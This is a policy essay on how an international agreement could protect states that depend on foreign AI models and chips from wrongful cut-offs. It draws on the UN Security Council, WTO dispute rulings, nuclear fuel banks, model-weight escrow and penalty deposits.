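Six days after the vetoes on Iran, the Security Council met to discuss AI. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the session, and members heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue, and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, the Council held its first meeting on the risks of AI in 2023 and another in 2024. It held a further debate in September 2025.

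Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat none of its members could contain alone. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed "narrow" agreements that every state can support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common standards for testing models. These proposals would suit a body with vetoes. A promise to withdraw chips from a state that breaks an agreement would be much harder to agree on, because a permanent member might have to apply it to an ally.

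Delangue spoke of the gap between a few countries with powerful AI and the rest of the world. A benefit-sharing agreement would be meant to narrow that gap, but accounts of the meeting mention no proposal for sharing or withdrawing benefits, and they record no vote or resolution.

The members disagreed about what kind of institution they wanted. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and asked governments to develop their own expertise and share good practice. Fu Cong called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Barrot wanted an international framework, and Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to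 construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

Several members were also reluctant to give the Council a larger role. IPS Journal reports that many of them did not want the Council's work to intrude on other UN agencies that deal with AI. The journal's commentary concludes that it is still unclear who is in charge when something goes wrong.

The session showed that the permanent members can discuss AI as a threat to international security without blocking one another. It did not test the veto, because no one asked the Council to decide anything a member might want to stop. The current deadlock over Iran arose only after governments had to apply an agreed penalty to a particular state.

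### Does the veto keep great powers inside?

Defenders of the veto argue that great powers would leave or ignore an organisation that could outvote them on security. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Germany, Japan and Italy left it in the 1930s. The UN has kept all five permanent members. Much else changed too, including the arrival of nuclear weapons, so the comparison is only suggestive.

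When the Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, Russia and China had negotiated the text and voted for it, and a committee was able to oversee the sanctions. The same sanctions returned in 2025 over their objections, and the committee has not functioned since. The snapback avoided the two vetoes but did not secure Russian and Chinese cooperation afterwards. An AI penalty that needed Chinese chipmakers to join a cut-off would face the same difficulty if Beijing had opposed it from the start.

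Other evidence suggests great powers will accept some defeats. Russia and China lost the IAEA Board's vote on Iran by 23 to 3 and did not leave the Agency. Russia also remained in the OPCW after losing the votes to investigate and suspend Syria. They may tolerate such defeats because these bodies can do little to them directly and the Security Council, where they have a veto, controls the heaviest penalties. A treaty body that could order a great power to supply AI chips would demand much more of it.

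This leaves some room for compromise. The United States and China might insist on a veto over any order to provide new chips or models, since nobody can force them to sign a treaty without one. Their claim to a veto over findings of fact is weaker. A report that a recipient stayed within its training limit would not oblige the United States to send it anything, but it would make a false accusation much harder to maintain.

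The United States may refuse even that, given Trump's remarks to the General Assembly. States that wanted American chips would then have to choose between an agreement with a full veto and no agreement. An agreement with a veto could still be worth signing for its inspections and notice period. But a recipient would be unwise to give up its own AI programme expecting the Security Council to defend its supply.

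## Would a provider obey an outside ruling?

Even an AI council with a fair voting rule would depend on the provider to carry out its decisions. Judges can declare a cut-off wrongful and order the provider to end it, but only the provider can reopen the recipient's accounts or ship the next batch of chips. If it disagrees with the ruling, it can refuse to act.

Other governments can do more to back an order to stop supplying than an order to resume. If a provider keeps serving a recipient that has broken its commitments, they can still withhold what they supply themselves, but if a provider refuses to resume, they cannot switch on its model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that export controls belong to states, not to the IAEA, and that a body governing computing power would also need states to act together beyond its own mandate.

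A recipient could look for protection in law, if disobedience cost the provider enough, or in a reserve that the provider does not control.

### How the WTO punishes a refusal

Governments obey most World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings, although the WTO cannot fine them or seize their property. *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025) calls the WTO's dispute system perhaps the most successful in international law, because members accept compulsory judgement and comply in the vast majority of cases.

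A WTO member that loses a case must change the offending measure, normally within a set period. If it does not, it can offer compensation, but only as a temporary substitute. As a last resort, the winner can suspend trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

The WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, must let the country that won a case retaliate unless all the members present agree to refuse. The winner can block a refusal by objecting, so permission is almost automatic. The Iran snapback also restored sanctions by default, but the WTO requires a panel to find a breach first.

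WTO arbitrators limit retaliation to the harm done. Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that WTO case law treats compliance as the general purpose of retaliation but gives more weight to rebalancing trade when it sets the amount. An AI provider might therefore accept the penalty and keep defying the ruling. If a cut-off gave it diplomatic leverage worth 50 and the recipient could impose tariffs worth only 30, defiance would leave it better off. WTO remedies also don't cover past harm, so a provider that restored access on the last day allowed would face no penalty for the months before.

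Small states may also struggle to enforce rulings they win. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Tariffs on American goods would mainly have raised prices for Antiguans, so the arbitrators let the country suspend its protection of American intellectual property instead. More than ten years later, Antigua was still complaining that the United States had not settled the dispute. Many recipients of AI benefits would have little more bargaining power than Antigua.

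The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. It has had too few since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers. The Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can block the vote on retaliation indefinitely by appealing. The European Union, China and other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

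Most of the WTO's good record on compliance comes from the years before a member disabled its appeals court by blocking the appointment of judges. An AI treaty that let each member block appointments would let a provider do the same. To prevent this, the treaty could keep judges in office until their successors arrive, or let an outside official fill any post that stays empty for three months.

### Equal terms for a voluntary benefit

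The WTO has also ruled on the conditions that a rich government attached to a benefit it had no duty to offer. The EU charged lower tariffs on goods from twelve countries with serious drug problems, eleven in Latin America plus Pakistan, according to Agence Europe's *WTO Appellate Body reverses some conclusions reached initially on trade preferences* (2004). India, which was not on the list, complained.

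A WTO panel sided with India in December 2003, but the Appellate Body took a narrower view the following April. According to USTR's *Conditions for the Granting of Tariff Preferences to Developing Countries*, the Appellate Body ruled that the EU could treat developing countries differently, but only if it made identical treatment available to all those with the same development, financial and trade needs. The EU still lost because its list was closed and it had set no objective criteria by which another country with a similar drug problem could qualify.

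In 2005 the EU replaced the scheme with one open to any economically vulnerable developing country that adopted a set of international conventions. The EU thus changed the terms of a benefit after an outside ruling, but it gave up little by complying because it kept its right to attach conditions and had no security interest in leaving India out.

The ruling concerned tariff preferences, so it would not automatically cover access to an AI model, but drafters could copy its principle. The provider would have to publish the conditions for the benefit, offer it to every state that met them and treat similar breaches alike. If it cut off Kenya for exceeding the training limit by 20 per cent but only warned a military ally that had done the same, Kenya could win its case without proving a bad motive. The rule would not help if the provider withdrew the benefit from everyone, as Anthropic did in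 June 2026.

### Who decides what national security requires

A provider that cuts off AI access will often cite national security, and trade law has an exception for that. WTO members may take action they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". For years governments disagreed about whether a panel could question such a claim.

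In April 2019, a panel ruled in a case that Ukraine had brought over Russia's restrictions on the transit of Ukrainian goods across Russian territory. Russia argued that the panel had no power to examine its security claim, and the United States, a third party in the case, also regarded such claims as beyond review. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measures had a plausible connection to it, but it left Russia wide freedom to judge what was necessary. Russia won on the facts, since its relations with Ukraine had plainly become an emergency by 2014.

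In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled against the United States on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey about the tariffs that President Trump had placed on steel and aluminium in 2018. The panels found no emergency in international relations that could justify the tariffs. President Biden's administration rejected their reasoning and said it would not remove the tariffs in response to the rulings. It appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case.

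Two presidents from rival parties have refused to let an outside panel judge American security claims in a dispute about metal. An AI treaty that sent such claims to a panel would require Washington to accept that kind of review for advanced AI, which is much more closely linked to security than most steel.

Review could still help a recipient. The 2019 panel's test would have required Washington in June 2026 to identify an emergency and connect it to the order against Anthropic, which it never did in public. Washington might have passed, because the panel's plausibility standard is low. But a ruling against Washington would have given other governments a reason to help the customers who had lost access, or to refuse similar requests.

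### A bank for nuclear fuel

The recipient could draw on a reserve instead of waiting for the provider to obey. The nuclear industry has built two such reserves because states that buy enriched uranium have long feared political cut-offs like the one at Tarapur. Some use that fear to justify their own enrichment plants. Harvey explains in *From Theory to Reality* that this worries other governments because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can, with relatively small modifications, make uranium for weapons.

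It took thirteen years to get from the idea of an IAEA-owned reserve to a full warehouse. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, pledged $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if others gave $100 million. The donors met that condition in 2009, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Fact Sheet*. Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* lists the other contributions: about $49.5 million from the United States, about $32 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, $5 million from Norway and $400,000 from Kazakhstan.

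The IAEA's Board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it at a metallurgical plant. The last uranium arrived in December 2019. Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that the bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large reactor or to refuel it three times. Donations should cover the bank's costs until 2036. Since the world had around 440 power reactors in 2021, the bank could help one or two countries through a supply interruption but could not replace a major supplier.

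### Who may draw on it

The IAEA sets five conditions for a member state that wants uranium from the bank:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to one of its nuclear power plants.
- It cannot get the uranium on the market, from another state or in any other way.
- The IAEA's most recent safeguards report concluded that it had not diverted declared nuclear material.
- The Board of Governors has no issue about its safeguards under consideration.
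- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which must also cover the uranium it receives.

The Director General confirms that the request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed, but the Board does not vote on it, so no supplier can veto a delivery. The recipient pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel and may not enrich it further or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement.

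In an earlier paper, the NTI, which made the first pledge, asked whether the Board, the Director General or a panel of arbitrators should judge a customer's good standing. The bank leaves the decision to one official who applies published criteria, which makes it quicker and less political than a council. But the Board still has indirect influence, because a state with an open safeguards issue cannot draw on the bank, even if the Board has not found that the state did anything wrong.

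That exclusion matters for AI because a provider that cuts off a recipient will often accuse it of wrongdoing too. If the accusation alone closed the reserve, the provider could take away both the recipient's supply and its backup. Harvey answers that a majority of the Board could reject a spurious charge. That helps when a charge has no evidence behind it, but inspectors may need years to resolve a plausible one, as they did in Iran. An innocent state could be shut out of the bank for much of that time.

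An AI reserve could instead stay open until a verifier reported that a breach was more likely than not, or close for no more than 60 days while inspectors examined an accusation. A violator might then be able to use it for a few weeks. If the reserve supplied only the computing power that hospitals and tax offices needed, it would add little to a forbidden training run.

The bank protects a state that meets the IAEA's conditions from a supplier that demands more, but it does not help a state that disputes those conditions. India, for example, could not have used such a bank during the Tarapur dispute, because it had refused the inspections that a comprehensive safeguards agreement requires.

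### The reserve that Russia keeps

Russia set up a larger reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, which became operational in December 2010. It holds 120 tonnes of uranium, about two full reactor loads. Nuclear Engineering International reported its value as roughly $250 million. Russia owns the uranium and pays for its upkeep.

Harvey writes in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* that the IAEA's Director General would decide whether a state qualified for uranium from the reserve and, if it did, ask Russia for the uranium, which Russia has agreed to supply. The eligibility rules resemble those in Kazakhstan, and the recipient would pay the market price. According to Horner in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, the uranium would go to St Petersburg, where Russia would transfer it to the IAEA, which would immediately transfer it to the customer.

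Until then the uranium is on Russian soil, so Angarsk protects a country against a cutoff by any supplier except Russia. The bank in Kazakhstan is more independent because the IAEA owns the stock, but Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China. The French shipment that crossed Russia in 2019 took more than four weeks. The customer must then find a plant to turn the uranium into reactor fuel. Owning a reserve is worth less if a government on the route, or the only company able to prepare the fuel, can keep the customer from getting it.

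Britain proposed a way to strengthen the provider's promise without storing anything. Under its enrichment bond, which the Board approved in March 2011, a supplier government agrees in advance to grant export licences whenever the Director General certifies that the recipient has met its non-proliferation commitments. Harvey concedes that the supplier could still break its promise and that no court would penalise it. But the supplier could no longer plausibly claim that the recipient was at fault.

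A similar bond would suit AI better than a general promise of good faith. Washington could issue a licence for a recipient's chips and model access that stayed valid as long as an independent verifier certified compliance. It might refuse, as the European Union's failed request for a guarantee suggests. If it agreed, a president who wanted to stop supply would have to break a specific commitment rather than use discretion he already had.

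### What can an unused reserve prove?

Nobody had asked for uranium from the Kazakh bank by August 2024, according to the plant that operates it (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, 2024). *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Вологодская, 2026) reported that all 60 containers were still in the warehouse in January 2026. No release from Angarsk is publicly known either.

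Supporters can argue that the banks deter cut-offs just by existing. A supplier gains less from threatening a customer that has another source of uranium, so it may never make the threat. The banks' uranium would then go unused, just as it would if no supplier had ever considered a cut-off.

The market may work well enough that customers don't need the bank. Horner reported at the outset that shipments would take place "rarely, if ever", and the Board stated in its resolution that a well-functioning market already assured supply. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine led many customers of its nuclear industry to look for other suppliers, but more than two years later none had turned to the bank.

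World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* quotes a complaint from John Ritch, who then led the World Nuclear Association, an industry group. He said nobody had described a case in which governments denied fuel to a country that kept its commitments but then supplied that country through the IAEA. His objection is strong if all suppliers act together. It is weaker if one government cuts off a customer for its own reasons, because the IAEA's Director General can release the uranium without asking that government.

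The banks' effect on enrichment is just as hard to measure, and they do not require recipients to give up enrichment. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* explains that early proposals did require this, and that developing countries remained suspicious after the condition was dropped. Eight of the IAEA Board's 35 members, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, voted against the Angarsk plan in 2009 because they feared it would erode their right to nuclear technology. An AI agreement would require recipients to limit their own development from the start, so it would face stronger objections, and its reserve would have to be more convincing.

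The record shows only that governments can agree on a uranium reserve, pay for it and put one official in charge of releases. No one knows whether the uranium would arrive during a serious dispute with a large supplier.

### Computing power in a third country

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that most studies that borrow from the IAEA also stress how much AI differs from nuclear technology. For a reserve, the main difference is that uranium keeps its value, while AI chips last only three to five years. Fuel that arrived in Kazakhstan in 2019 should still be useful in 2036, but a computing reserve would need four to six complete sets of chips over the same seventeen years.

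The reserve also needs a host that the provider does not control. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, which leaves roughly 5 per cent for all other countries combined. A reserve in Switzerland, for example, would probably run on American chips, and the US government could threaten to withhold replacements.

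Still, the chips already installed could give the recipient a year or more to find another supplier. Unlike uranium, computing power does not have to sit idle until an emergency. The reserve could sell its capacity to ordinary customers on the condition that they give it up when a recipient loses its supply. Their payments would cover some of the cost of new chips.

How large the reserve should be depends on whether cut-offs happen one at a time or together. Suppose ten states share a reserve that can serve only one of them, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful cut-off in any year. If these chances were independent, two or more states would need the reserve in only about 9 per cent of years. In June 2026, however, a single order cut off every foreign customer from the same two models on one evening. In a case like that, the reserve would leave nine of the ten states without help.

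A computing reserve also needs a model to run. The recipient could use a freely downloadable one, but if its software depended on the provider's closed model, the reserve alone would not restore the service.

### Model weights in escrow

The provider could place a copy of the model's weights in escrow with a third party, which would release it only under agreed conditions. If reviewers found a cut-off wrongful and the provider refused to restore access, the third party would run the model for the recipient. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a related arrangement for a jointly trained model. A licensed organisation in a member state would receive the weights and offer access to users there, so that those users would not depend on a distant server. The paper compares this arrangement with President Eisenhower's early idea of an international bank for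 nuclear material.

An escrowed model soon falls behind newer ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of model capability. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead in this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that a typical model held it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

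How far an escrowed model falls behind the frontier matters more than whether it loses the lead. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. In a separate analysis, it found that the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points since January 2026. If the frontier keeps rising at that rate, a leading model placed in escrow would fall 8 points behind in about six and a half months. After that, a recipient that only wanted the most capable backup could do as well by downloading an open-weight model for free. Epoch AI also puts the gap at four months, which would make the copy's useful life even shorter.

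The comparison understates the value of escrow in one respect. A tax office that has tested its software on one model may prefer that model to a slightly better one it hasn't tested. An old escrowed copy would let the office keep working while it tested a replacement. In the earlier hold-up example, the provider could impose new demands costing up to 70, of which 50 came from the damage of an abrupt loss. If an escrowed copy reduced that damage to 10, the limit would fall to 30.

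The provider must also keep depositing new versions. It could refuse to make any of these deposits, and if the third party is abroad, the provider's government may require an export licence. A missed deposit would at least warn the recipient while its service was still running, so it could stop relying on the model for anything new.

### The danger of a stolen copy

Escrow gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. If, for illustration, each site had a 2 per cent chance of a theft each year, independent of the others, adding one escrow site to the developer's own would raise the annual chance of at least one theft from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent. Five escrow sites in different countries would raise it to about 11 per cent.

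Theft of model weights would do more lasting harm than theft from a fuel bank. A uranium thief would have to move tonnes of material in steel cylinders and then enrich it further before it could be used in a bomb. Stolen weights fit on a few storage drives, run immediately on suitable chips and can be copied without limit. A state denied the model for breaking the treaty might then obtain it anyway.

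Encryption would reduce the risk of theft before a release from escrow. The third party could hold the encrypted model while several governments held parts of the key, much like the arrangement for sharing the keys to AI chips. A thief who took only the encrypted file could not use the model. But the third party must decrypt the model to run it, so the risk would be greatest during the emergency that escrow is meant for.

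A provider is unlikely to deposit a model with dangerous hacking or biology abilities on these terms, and other states should not want it to. Escrow fits older or less capable models better, but downloadable substitutes for those are the easiest to find. Escrow is most useful for a narrow group of models that are safe enough to store abroad but hard for the recipient's public services to replace quickly.

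### Suspend first, review within a month

A treaty could accept that the provider will act first in an emergency, but limit how long it can act alone. The provider would suspend the benefit, notify the recipient and give its reasons. A verifier would report on the facts, and a panel would rule within 30 days. The provider would have to resume supply unless the panel upheld the suspension by that deadline.

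Letting the provider suspend benefits at once reduces missed breaches, but it would probably also cause more wrongful cut-offs, since the provider could act on weaker evidence. The deadline only limits how long those cut-offs last.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how quickly a breach does its damage. In an earlier example, a recipient put the harm from a wrongful cut-off, W, at nine times the harm from a missed breach, M, and wanted 90 per cent certainty before anyone acted. Suppose W is the harm from a full year without the benefit, spread evenly over the year. A wrongful suspension that lasts one month then does harm of W/12. If a month's delay would let a cheat finish a forbidden training run, waiting still risks the full harm M. Suspending does less expected harm than waiting once the probability of a breach exceeds (W/12) / (W/12 + M), which is about 43 per cent.

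If a month's delay would do only a twelfth of the harm, M shrinks by the same factor as W and the threshold returns to 90 per cent. The treaty should therefore allow emergency suspension only for a breach that could be completed before the panel rules, such as a training run in progress. A late report or a dispute over last year's records can wait for the panel's ruling.

The provider could still abuse the procedure. It could let one suspension lapse and begin another on a slightly different charge, so the treaty should require new evidence for a second suspension. It could claim that its evidence was too secret to show anyone. The panel could examine the evidence in private, but if the provider still refused to show it, supply should resume on the thirtieth day. The provider could also end every suspension after three weeks to avoid a ruling. The June 2026 controls lasted eighteen days,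 so a month-long review would not have reached a decision before they ended. The panel should finish its review even after supply resumes, because the recipient may still deserve compensation.

### Paying for a mistake

Permission to raise tariffs is not enough to compensate a wronged recipient. The recipient should recover what it paid for service it did not receive, the cost of moving to a substitute and the proven losses of its public services. Some of this compensation could be extra computing time or a longer contract. Compensation would not make up for a power grid that failed because the model protecting it went offline, which is a reason to have a backup as well.

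Collecting money awarded over a cut-off could be as hard as restoring the supply. A contract with the provider's company could send disputes to arbitration, and courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitral awards under a 1958 convention. But the company might have a defence if its government had ordered the cut-off, and a government can often claim immunity for its own property.

The provider could instead deposit money with a neutral bank when the agreement began. The panel could then pay the recipient without the provider's help, whereas it could not restore access to a hosted model without that help. Suppose the provider expects leverage worth 50 from an abusive suspension, and the panel detects 80 per cent of such abuses. To deter the abuse, the provider's loss if caught must exceed 50 / 0.8, or 62.5.

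A penalty that large could also discourage justified suspensions. If the panel wrongly condemned one good-faith suspension in ten, the provider would lose an average of 6.25 per good-faith suspension, and might leave some real breaches unpunished. After an honest mistake, the panel could compensate the recipient for its actual losses. It could take the whole deposit only if the provider had no serious evidence, or had demanded something unrelated to the treaty in return for restoring access.

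A very rich provider might choose to defy the ruling and lose its deposit. The recipient could then spend that money on another supplier, and if the agreement had created a reserve, it could draw on that without the provider's consent. A recipient with neither a deposit nor a reserve to draw on would still have no model after winning its case.
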